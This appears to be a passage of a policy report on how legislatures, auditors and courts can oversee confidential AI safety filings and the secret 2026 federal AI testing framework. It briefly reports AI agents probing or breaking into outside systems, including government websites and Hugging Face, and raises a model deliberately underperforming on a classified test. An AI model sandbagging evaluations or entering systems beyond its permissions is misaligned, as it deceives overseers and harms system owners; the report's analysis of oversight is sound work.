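Congressional committee staff would do most of the detailed work on AI filings, but the National Academy of Public Administration found that their number fell by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015. The number of hearings, where members and staff often learn a subject, fell by 63 per cent between the Congress that ended in 1981 and the one that ended in 2017. Senior congressional staff surveyed by the Congressional Management Foundation in 2016 reported that members lacked the time and resources to understand legislation.

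These figures are old, and they measure the number of staff rather than their skills. A committee could have fewer staff and still employ two excellent AI specialists, though pay makes that difficult. The House set a minimum staff salary of $45,000 in 2022 and caps salaries at a little over $200,000, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that cap.

The House allows only two aides in a member's personal office to hold clearances, which further limits who can advise the member. The member's best technical adviser cannot help assess test results if two other aides hold those clearances, or if the results are among the intelligence that personal aides may not see.

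On 16 April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI with company executives, academics and other experts. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story posted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, reports that members asked about pornographic deepfakes, federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and whether a model might refuse a military order on moral grounds. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits.

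None of the questions in the story concerned how to test a model or interpret the results. This is only weak evidence that members do not understand these subjects, since a reporter would naturally pick the most dramatic questions and the roundtable was not about a particular filing. Members do not need to master the details, but someone has to tell them which question to ask an agency's witness.

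State legislatures generally have less help. California and New York have professional legislatures that work for much of the year, and California has a fellowship programme that places PhD scientists with legislators and committees. Elsewhere, many members have other jobs. Texas holds a regular session of up to 140 days every two years, and New Hampshire pays legislators $100 a year. If these states copied California's system of confidential filings, they could receive several quarterly risk summaries before their legislatures next met. Their legislators would probably have to depend on a state auditor, a university or the agency they were supposed to oversee.

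### Borrowing the expertise

Congress could borrow specialists for a few months when a difficult filing arrived. GAO has done this for public studies. For its first technology assessment, on using biometrics at the border, it had the National Academies convene two meetings where 35 outside experts gave advice.

Many AI specialists work for the developers, or hope to. They may share an employer's view of which risks are realistic, and may be lenient toward a company that could hire them later. Fellowships do not remove this conflict of interest. In 2023, technology companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google funded a group of AI fellows who worked in Senate offices.

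Former employees of a developer know things that other experts may not. Someone who has run a company's tests will know how to make a result look reassuring, such as by giving the model too little time to finish its tasks. A committee could use former employees safely by barring them from reviewing filings by a recent employer or its close competitors, publishing their financial interests, and pairing them with academics who have never worked for a developer. These rules would shrink the already small pool of available experts.

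Legislatures could also hire an outside evaluator to write a report for them. How freely it could report would depend on who set its terms. For its review, METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication, in what both treated as a trial run. Anthropic removed nothing, but METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no veto. An evaluator working for a committee or GAO could give them its full findings even if the developer or the agency objected. It would still need access to the agency's records, which only the law or the agency could give it.

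AI tools could help staff with the reading. A current model can compare a 186-page report with the previous edition, list every figure that changed and explain unfamiliar terms, which might take a staff member several days. But the House has been slow to adopt such tools. The Committee on House Administration warned in 2024 that Congress's technology lagged behind the executive branch's, and that the gap would increasingly affect staff's ability to conduct oversight.

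In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) told a House subcommittee that approving a new tool could take more than a year, that the House's AI centre had no dedicated staff or budget, and that the staff she trained felt behind and unsure what the rules allowed. She works for a nonprofit that helps Congress use AI and was asking for money for a training office, but the House can easily check how long approvals take.

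Staff who use an AI model to assess a confidential filing would need to run it on a secure system, so that the filing does not leak to the company that supplies the model. If they ask a developer's model whether that developer's safety report is convincing, the model's training may influence its answer. Using models from two rival companies would help, as long as staff checked important claims against the documents.

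### Whether expertise or access is the tighter limit

For now, lack of access appears to limit oversight more than lack of technical expertise. An investigator with no technical training could discover from the agency's records that officials had changed a test's pass mark after seeing the score, which even an expert engineer could not learn from the agency's annual report alone.

Experts have also run into this limit. The CIA refused to tell GAO how many classified computer systems the CIA had, even though GAO had staff with high-level clearances. METR, which has some of the most experienced evaluators in the field, discovered the missing survey answer because Anthropic privately told it about the follow-up conversations with employees.

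In 2026, members of Congress asked Anthropic about cybersecurity incidents during tests of its models. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they complained of the company's "unwillingness to provide Members of Congress with the information we requested". They still drew a serious criticism from the dates Anthropic did provide, which showed that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months and that the company began looking through its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Without technical training, the members could see that the delay was a problem, but finding out why it happened required the company's records.

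Overseers most need technical expertise when an agency has followed every procedure and still reached the wrong conclusion, perhaps because it has too few specialists of its own. An auditor might confirm that officials ran a classified cyber test, recorded the score and met the deadline, but miss that the model had deliberately performed badly. Checking for that would require a specialist with access to the full test records as well as the score.

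If Congress gained full access, its committees would soon receive more quarterly summaries, incident reports and test results than their present staff could read, let alone judge. GAO's science team is the most practical place to add the missing specialists, because GAO already has a permanent staff and a legal right to most agencies' records. Hiring the specialists and getting them security clearances could take a year or more, so Congress would have to start before the first filings arrived.

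## Whether agencies and overseers can keep filings safe

Any specialist Congress hires to read AI filings could leak them, and a hacker could steal them from the specialist's computer. This added risk is the main argument for denying overseers access. The strength of that argument depends on how well the agencies themselves protect the filings. Auditors know how to check this, and several breaches of similar systems show what can go wrong.

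### What a security audit examines

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires an annual independent evaluation of each federal agency's information security. An agency's inspector general either conducts the evaluation or hires an outside auditor. The law also covers computers that contractors run for the agency.

An auditor using the same approach on a system for AI filings would examine six things:

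- **Who may log in.** The auditor compares the active accounts with the staff who need the filings for their work. People who changed jobs months ago often still have access.
- **Whether the system logs access.** It should record who opened, copied or deleted each filing, and someone should review those records. If a risk summary reached a rival company, investigators would start with these logs.
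- **Encryption.** The agency should encrypt filings both in storage and when it sends them, and keep the keys where someone who steals the files cannot reach them.
- **Contractors.** The auditor checks whether outside firms follow the same rules as the agency's staff, and whether their access ends with the contract.
- **Retention.** A hacker cannot steal a filing that the agency has lawfully destroyed. But destroying filings too soon would also remove the evidence an overseer needs.
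- **Breach notice.** An agency must tell Congress about a major incident within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that one occurred. FISMA sets no similar deadline for telling a company that someone may have read its trade secrets.

Inspectors general rate each agency's security programme on a five-level scale and generally treat the fourth level as effective. For fiscal year 2020, they found effective programmes at only seven of 23 large civilian agencies. These ratings are old and cover whole agencies, so they are weak evidence about any particular filing system.

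The annual review also tests only a sample of systems, which might not include the one that holds AI filings. For national security systems, the agency's head chooses the evaluator, so the head of the NSA could choose who checks the computers holding the agency's classified AI tests.

Auditors can also find a weakness that an agency then fails to fix in time. In November 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, reported that 11 of the agency's 47 major systems lacked a valid security authorisation. The inspector general recommended that the agency consider shutting them down, but it kept them running. Hackers were already inside its network, and they stole background-check records on 21.5 million people.

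### Breaches of other confidential filings

The Chemical Security Assessment Tool may be the closest comparison to an AI filing portal. Companies used this online system to send the government their security plans for plants that held dangerous chemicals. It belonged to CISA, which is now part of the federal AI testing scheme.

Hackers broke into the tool between 23 and 26 January 2024 through a remote-access device made by Ivanti. On 19 January, CISA had ordered other agencies to protect themselves against flaws in these devices. The hackers installed a program that let them run commands on the device, but CISA found no evidence that they went any further or took data. CISA had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the hackers' reach. It still treated the intrusion as a major incident because information on more than 100,000 people might have been exposed.

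CISA did less well at limiting how long it kept data and at notifying the people affected. The law authorising the chemical security programme had expired in July 2023, but the tool still held the names of workers that companies had submitted for terrorism checks since 2015. CISA did not warn the companies until June 2024. It had no contact details for many of the workers, so it asked the companies to tell them.

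The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suffered a more damaging intrusion in 2016. Its EDGAR system receives financial reports from public companies and then publishes them. Companies could submit a test filing first, and some included their real results. Hackers exploited a flaw in the test system to read those results before publication. According to the SEC's lawsuit, traders used them to make at least $4.1 million from at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016.

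SEC staff detected the intrusion in 2016 and fixed the flaw. But the agency said it learned only in August 2017 that someone might have traded on the information, and it announced the hack the next month. An AI agency could make a similar mistake if it kept drafts of incident reports on a less secure server than the final versions.

Email can be another weak point. In February 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a Treasury bureau that supervises banks, discovered that intruders had been reading its staff's email through an administrator's account. They reportedly had access for more than a year and could see about 150,000 messages, some about banks' financial condition. JPMorgan Chase and BNY then reportedly sent the bureau less information electronically. This is some evidence that poor security at an agency can make companies less forthcoming, even if no overseer has seen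 their files.

The Environmental Protection Agency has kept chemical companies' secrets since the 1970s. In 1982 it mistakenly released the confidential formula of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup to a lawyer who had requested records under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2019 its inspector general found that systems the agency used for pesticide registration needed better database security and better handling of known vulnerabilities.

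Auditors have also questioned how much chemical information needs protection. GAO reported in 2005 that companies claimed some information as confidential in about 95 per cent of their notices about new chemicals, and that the EPA lacked the resources to challenge many claims. If AI developers mark almost everything secret, an agency will have trouble giving special protection to the few dangerous details.

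Despite these problems, Congress widened access to confidential chemical data in 2016. The EPA may now share the data with state governments that need it to administer or enforce a law, if they agree to protect it with procedures comparable to the EPA's own.

### GAO's review of DOGE's access

In 2025 the President told agencies to give DOGE, his cost-cutting team, "full and prompt access" to their unclassified records and computer systems. Senior Democrats on several congressional committees and five other Democratic members asked GAO to examine what happened. Its auditors began in March 2025 and finished 18 months later. They wanted to know which systems DOGE staff could enter, whether agencies had enforced their own security rules, and whether DOGE staff had followed them.

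GAO's *DOGE* (2026) covers the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Department of Education, the SEC, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Small Business Administration (SBA) and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The first four reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, which held personal information and were used to manage contracts, grants, staff and money.

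None of the six agencies gave GAO everything it asked for. Bracken's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) describes many of the gaps. *Six Agencies Let DOGE Into the Building* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post about the review, has more on the agencies' reasons.

| Agency | What it gave GAO | What it withheld | Its reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Levels of access to eight systems; proof that six DOGE staff had a privacy briefing and four finished security training | Proof that the others finished the training | Called the inquiry a "fishing expedition" that disrupted its work |
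| Education | Security rules signed by five of six DOGE staff | The sixth signed copy; the level of access two of the staff had | Lawsuits; privacy of DOGE staff |
| SEC | Proof of basic training for two DOGE staff; evidence of one background check under way and one from 2017 | Whether the person passed the 2017 check; whether staff needed more training to use a contracts system | Said some information was protected; disputed GAO's authority |
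| NOAA | Partial information on systems | Any information on security controls | Disputed GAO's authority |
| SBA | No information on systems or controls | Everything GAO asked for on both subjects | None |
| VA | No information on systems or controls | Everything GAO asked for on both subjects | Confirmed in June 2026 that it would not explain |

NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO could not conduct an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, its senior member from the minority party. According to Bureaucracy Times, the SEC also maintained that only a committee or its chair could request an audit. The argument has some basis, since the law refers to requests from committees. But the law also lets GAO start a review on its own initiative, so a defect in the request should not have ended GAO's right to the records.

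Bracken quoted GAO's reply that it had "ample statutory authority" for the work. GAO said it had previously obtained this kind of information from these and other agencies and had protected it.

GAO could not establish whether DOGE staff were able to read personal information or change data in particular systems. It also could not confirm that the agencies had put the necessary safeguards in place. It therefore concluded that Congress and the public "lack assurance" that DOGE staff had protected the information properly. The review shows that agencies can prevent an auditor from finding out whether anyone stole or misused data, but it is not evidence that anyone did.

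The dispute could affect AI filings because NOAA and CAISI both belong to the Commerce Department. If the department took the same position on an audit of CAISI, members of the minority party might be unable to get one unless GAO started it on its own or the majority agreed to request it.

Two GAO reviews from April 2026 show how much more an auditor can learn when an agency provides its records. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO found no evidence that DOGE staff had entered any of the personnel systems they had requested access to.

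GAO checked the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which handles federal payments, against 14 security controls and found serious weaknesses. DOGE staff had broad access to information in three of the bureau's payment systems between 20 January and 11 April 2025. According to Government Executive, the Treasury had accidentally given one DOGE employee the power to change a payment system, though he did not use the system during that time. Its security tools also failed to stop him from improperly sending unencrypted data. FedScoop reported that nobody told one departing DOGE employee about the duty to protect data after leaving.

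GAO made six recommendations to the bureau, which agreed with three and did not state a position on the other three. The bureau had not carried out any of the six by September 2026. An auditor examining the Treasury's part in the federal AI testing scheme would have reason to check for the same weaknesses.

### AI agents on government websites

Agencies may also have to protect filings from the AI systems that the filings describe. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had interacted with government websites in unexpected ways. Reuters' *OpenAI’s models accessed public US Census, SEC data, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) identified the sites as SEC.gov, Investor.gov and Census.gov.

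The data that OpenAI's models accessed on government websites was already public. Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that OpenAI found no use of SEC passwords, no access to nonpublic information and no changes to SEC systems. The company said most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research. Elliott and Huo (2026) described the access to the SEC and Commerce Department sites as unauthorised in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, but the agencies also said no private data had been exposed.

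The research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found rogue activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at state websites, including some in California, Illinois and New York. It could not clearly attribute all of this activity to OpenAI.

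None of these incidents exposed a confidential AI filing. But Commerce and those three states hold such filings or soon will, so a security audit should test whether an AI agent could get into their systems. It should also check that staff can tell an agent's activity from a developer's legitimate use of the portal.

### The missing audit of AI filings

No inspector general, state auditor or GAO team appears to have published an audit of how an agency secures confidential AI filings, perhaps partly because the arrangements are so new.

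A broader security review might have covered some of the computers involved, or auditors might have reported on them in secret. FISMA does not require annual reviews of the states' own systems, including California's portal. Developers have to trust that portal without a published independent assessment of its security.

### Who leaks more, agencies or overseers?

These prominent cases, from both sides, show how confidential information has got out:

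| Date | Who held the information | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | A House committee and executive agencies | Someone gave the Pike committee's report to a journalist; investigators never identified the source |
| 1987 | Senate intelligence committee | Senator Patrick Leahy left the committee after showing a reporter an unclassified draft on the Iran-Contra affair |
| 1995 | House intelligence committee | Representative Robert Torricelli revealed the CIA's links to a Guatemalan officer implicated in killings |
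| 2010 | US Army | Chelsea Manning, a soldier, gave WikiLeaks about 700,000 documents |
| 2013 | NSA | Edward Snowden, a contractor, took up to 1.5 million documents, by a House committee's estimate |
| 2016–17 | NSA | An unknown group published the agency's hacking tools, and criminals and foreign governments used some of them |
| 2016–17 | CIA | Joshua Schulte, an employee, stole hacking tools, and WikiLeaks published details of them |
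| 2018–20 | Internal Revenue Service | Charles Littlejohn, a contractor, stole tax records and gave some to journalists |
| 2020–25 | Federal courts | Hackers breached the courts' electronic filing system more than once |

The largest known losses came from agencies. The two thefts of hacking tools are especially relevant because a classified AI cyber test could contain similarly dangerous information. The CIA's own review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency might never have noticed the theft if WikiLeaks had not published the material.

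Overseers have leaked too. James Wolfe, who ran security for the Senate intelligence committee, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, though prosecutors did not charge him with disclosing classified information. Hackers can also reach information on an overseer's computers, as the court breaches show. After the first breach, courts began requiring lawyers to file highly sensitive documents on paper or by other secure means.

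These cases do not show that a senator is more careful than an intelligence analyst. Millions of federal employees and contractors have had security clearances, far more than the number of legislators and their aides, so agencies would have more leaks even if everyone were equally trustworthy. Investigators also often fail to find out who gave a secret to a reporter.

Overseers also usually hold less material than agencies do, so they have less to leak. Torricelli could reveal what he had learned about one case, while Snowden could copy files from across the NSA. This difference would shrink if committees began keeping complete sets of AI test results on their own computers.

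Keeping information within a small group of senior officials does not guarantee its safety either. In March 2025, with no legislator or auditor involved, the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, accidentally added the editor of The Atlantic to a group chat on the messaging app Signal. Senior officials then used the chat to discuss plans for imminent air strikes in Yemen.

Hackers, contractors and agency staff have caused much larger losses than overseers have, and excluding Congress would not have prevented any of those losses. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that wider access for overseers is the main danger. The argument for limiting access to a few people remains strongest for information about unrepaired software flaws.

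The number of copies also matters. A filing that 20 cleared people read on one well-monitored system may be safer than one that five people keep in their email. FISMA does not require annual security reviews of Congress or the courts. GAO is also exempt but voluntarily follows the law's requirements, and other overseers could do the same before they start storing AI filings.

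## The unpublished federal framework for testing AI models in 2026

The federal framework for testing frontier models is unusually hard to oversee because the government has withheld both its rules and its results. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials met their 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The public can read only the executive order behind the framework.

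### What the order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark assesses a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets the threshold at which it becomes a covered frontier model. The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must first consult the National Cyber Director (the head of a White House office), the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. "Such a determination" could mean choosing the threshold, deciding that a particular model has reached it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists read it as both and criticised the overlap. On that reading, if the NSA's director set the threshold too high, few models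 would reach it, and the other officials have only a right to be consulted.

A developer can offer the government up to 30 days' early access to a model and can ask whether a model under development meets the threshold. It can also help choose the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order rules out any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. It also doesn't specify what agencies should do if a test goes badly.

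The framework does not require reports to Congress. The NSA's director can designate a model without notifying a committee, and the agencies do not have to publish the framework, count the models they test or send anything to an inspector general. Intelligence oversight laws fill part of this gap only if the tests qualify as intelligence activities.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out in July that the order also leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and relies on existing appropriations. It added that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

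### The June suspension

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to restrict two models. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, directed Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to a court complaint that the advocacy group Protect Democracy (2026) later filed, Anthropic did so within ninety minutes, and the government had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model.

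The department did not disclose its security concern at the time. Five senators later wrote that officials had described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls. On 26 June OpenAI also limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration.

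These events make the framework look less voluntary than it does in the order. A developer may refuse to give the government early access, but it now knows the Commerce Department can shut a model down in an afternoon. That threat could persuade more companies to cooperate, but it could also make them wary of showing officials a weakness they might use as grounds for a suspension.

### CAISI stops publishing

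CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models when officials told it in June to stop publishing its findings. The Wall Street Journal reported the instruction on 9 June, a week after the executive order. Before the instruction, CAISI had published some of its work, including a 1 May evaluation of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The halt seems to have been incomplete at first. In July, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published on its website a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. The assessment found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Officials may have allowed an exception for a foreign model, or the British partner may have wanted to publish. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News.

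Publishing some cyber findings could help attackers, but that risk does not explain why officials would withhold results on other subjects. Representative Ro Khanna complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer reported whether the models repeated Communist Party propaganda, although the administration had told CAISI in its own AI plan to study this and publish where appropriate.

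CAISI also lost two leaders between April and July. In April the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became CAISI's acting director while still running NIST. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

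### Four letters from Congress

Members of both parties wrote to the administration over the summer:

| Date | From | To | Request | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Senator Ted Budd (Republican) | National Cyber Director; President's science adviser | Let CAISI continue its work and publish where possible | None |
| 3 August | Senators Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner, Coons and Kelly (Democrats) | Three Cabinet secretaries; three White House officials | Answer nine questions about restrictions on models | 30 days after receipt |
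| 5 August | Senator Jim Banks (Republican) | Treasury Secretary | Consider five topics on unreleased models and brief his staff | 60 days |
| 13 August | Representative Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Commerce Secretary | Answer four questions about CAISI and Chinese models | 1 September |

Budd supported the administration's security aims and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he argued for publication mainly by citing competition with China. CAISI had warned American businesses in public reports about security flaws in DeepSeek's models, and outside researchers could build on its methods.

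The five Democratic senators asked the most detailed questions. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), they asked about the legal authority for restricting models, the standards for lifting a restriction, whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could contest a decision. They also asked about changes that officials had asked developers to make to their models, perhaps under threat of export controls, and how the administration recorded those conversations. Auditors would also need to know about the records, because an informal demand by telephone may leave nothing to inspect.

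*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) identifies Warner as vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which makes him a member of the Gang of Eight. He may already have known more than the letter suggests, since it asked for an unclassified answer that the public could read. If he did not, even a senator in that group had to request the basic rules by letter.

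Banks was concerned with models that developers use internally and do not release. He cited two recent cases in his letter, reproduced in *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI took several days to realise that its own system was responsible. Anthropic had disclosed that its models, one of them an internal research model, had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The executive order handles such models poorly because its 30-day access period leads up to a release, and a company that keeps a model for its own staff may never plan one, although a developer can ask the government to assess a model under development.

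Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on competition with China, asked directly about CAISI in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). He wanted to know why its director had changed more than once, why reports had been blocked, and why documents about its testing agreements with companies had been removed. The letter describes Fall in one place as having resigned and in another, citing press reports, as having been ousted.

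None of these letters could compel an answer. Committees can issue subpoenas, but individual members and a committee's minority acting alone can't. The administration may have replied to some of the letters privately, but Democrats were still asking for the framework two months later, according to Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, however, had reportedly seen the draft and jointly submitted edits to it, according to the law blog Data Privacy and Security Insider.

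### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. Unlike a senator's letter, a FOIA request gives the sender a right to go to court. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked each office for six categories of records: the framework's text, the companies involved and the legal authority behind it, and the terms, participants and legal authority for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July under the same executive order.

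The group asked the agencies to expedite its request because developers release new models every few weeks or months. The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it lacked the resources to answer within 20 days. The science office said the group had to submit the request through a different channel, and the other two agencies did not respond within the ten days the law allows for deciding whether to expedite.

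Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would apply before the case is decided, and supported the request with six declarations, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). A week later, 28 organisations asked for the framework in the coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

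Within two weeks, the science office released the first records, 132 pages with nearly all of them redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that they disclosed almost nothing except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September the parties told the court that Protect Democracy had dropped its request for lists of the participating companies but still wanted the framework, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners and the legal authority.

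On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported on 2 November that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Such agreements commonly set dates for an agency's response but leave it free to claim exemptions, so the refusal does not necessarily break the September agreement.

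The government did have to supply an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes its contents:

- A seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government offered as its record on legal authority.
- Twenty-eight messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, identifying the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

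The index contains more information than the 132 redacted pages. It shows that officials approved partners both before and after they finished the framework, and that the framework is only seven pages long. That could hold a threshold score or a sensitive procedure, but hardly a full set of tests.

The index also leaves it unclear whether the framework is classified. The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which protects only information that the executive has properly classified. The executive order calls for a classified benchmark but does not describe the framework as classified. In August a White House official had told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy took this as an admission that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified the document later, or it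 may contain a few classified lines. If only a few lines are classified, the law would normally require officials to release the rest, but they said that no part of any record could be separated and released.

A judge could resolve much of this by reading seven pages in private. No judge appears to have ruled on the exemptions by early December.

### The autumn reorganisation

*What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence in the autumn, though some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. CAISI became CAISSI, and Trump established a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes critics who said the new body "isn't the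 answer".

The change in who CAISSI reports to could matter more than its name. The Associated Press story about staff reporting informally to a White House office relied on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current employees. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

Supporters of the arrangement argue that it could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because CAISSI is small and has a part-time director. In June the government suspended two leading models in an afternoon. Testers with direct access to the White House might be able to explain how serious a jailbreak is before officials make such a decision, while a warning that has to pass through NIST and the Commerce Secretary could arrive too late.

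Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the unit's findings to please the technology industry. Trump has called on leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing", and a test showing that a company had failed to police itself would embarrass both him and the company. Officials could mute findings without falsifying anything, by asking for another round of tests or leaving a report in draft until the model had been on sale for months.

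So far the evidence does not favour either side. A permanent director, a larger budget or a return to publishing would suggest that the unit has gained standing. Drafts that became milder after White House comments would support the critics.

The Super Intelligence Force may be easier to inspect than the White House office. The Intelligence Community's inspector general can review programmes within the Director's authority, and the intelligence committees would have a strong claim to information about them. But moving AI testing closer to intelligence could weaken other overseers, as happened to GAO when the government reclassified the FBI's counterterrorism work.

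### A White House without an inspector general

The Executive Office of the President has no inspector general, though it includes two offices that have had central roles in the testing scheme, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Commerce Department's inspector general can read a CAISI report and staff emails about it, but has no right to see a White House official's notes on the report or to learn what the President's advisers said about whether to act on it.

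The cyber director's office also holds confidential filings, the customer lists used to choose trusted partners. A rival could learn from them which banks, hospitals or utilities buy a developer's models. FISMA requires an annual security evaluation even at an agency without an inspector general, but the head of such an agency hires the auditor.

GAO has had trouble getting records from the White House before. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of an energy policy task force, and a federal judge dismissed the case because GAO's head lacked standing. Congress strengthened GAO's right to sue in 2017, but the exception for internal deliberations remains.

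A Senate bill, S. 2219, would create an inspector general for the Executive Office. An inspector general with the usual powers could read the seven-page framework, compare CAISI's drafts with the versions that reached the President's advisers, and check who had opened the customer lists. The inspector general could also tell Congress if the White House refused access.

Presidents would probably object that aides will not give frank advice if an inspector can read it. Congress has handled a similar objection at the Treasury by letting the Secretary block certain reviews, as long as Congress hears about it. The inspector's independence would be a harder problem, because the President could remove the person examining the President's closest staff. The bill would also need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the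 current session ends on 3 January 2027.

### The scheme against the four tests

The administration largely decides whether overseers are told about the tests. The intelligence committees may have received secret briefings. Other committees with a claim to the subject, such as Senate Commerce and House Science, have no guarantee of being told when the NSA has designated a model or CAISSI has found a problem. In their August letter, the five senators reminded the administration that it must keep Congress "fully apprised" when it uses powers that Congress delegated, such as export controls.

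CAISI's halt on publication also makes the filings harder to understand. Its public evaluations let congressional staff see, without a clearance, how government testers compared models and explained their results. Budd's office could cite two of them. Staff who later gain access to a classified result will have fewer recent examples to compare it with.

Congress can still act, but cutting funding, its usual method, would be hard. The scheme relies on existing appropriations, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027, so committees have no obvious budget line to cut. Congress had more leverage through the renewal of a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Those protections were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a senior official said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally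 challenged" without renewal. Congress could have demanded the framework in return for a long renewal. Instead, the Senate passed a bill in August to extend the protections until 11 December, as part of a measure to keep the government open.

The order does more to protect information than to ensure that it is judged independently. When a developer gives the government access, the order requires safeguards for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider risks. But the NSA's director makes the key determination, White House offices help choose who gets a model early, and the unit with the most experience of publishing evaluations now answers informally to a White House office.

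## Who checks state AI regulators in California, New York and Illinois

The White House has kept its testing framework secret, but public statutes set out what state agencies must do with AI filings and whom they must tell. In California, New York and Illinois, the agency has to tell legislators very little, although each state already has an auditor who could find out much more.

### What California's office must do with a filing

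The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office quarterly summaries about internal use.

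The Act gives the office a mixture of duties and choices:

- It must review every incident report from a developer, but it may ignore reports from the public.
- It must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". The Act doesn't expressly require anyone to review them.
- It may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Internal-use summaries are not on the list of documents it may send.
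- Before sending a report, it must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.
- From 1 January 2027 it must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the Governor, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

The Act does not forbid the office from showing a legislator a summary, but a cautious official could refuse by citing the need-to-know rule and the missing item on the list. Also, every factor the office must weigh is a reason to withhold a report. An official could comply with the Act without ever sending the Legislature anything.

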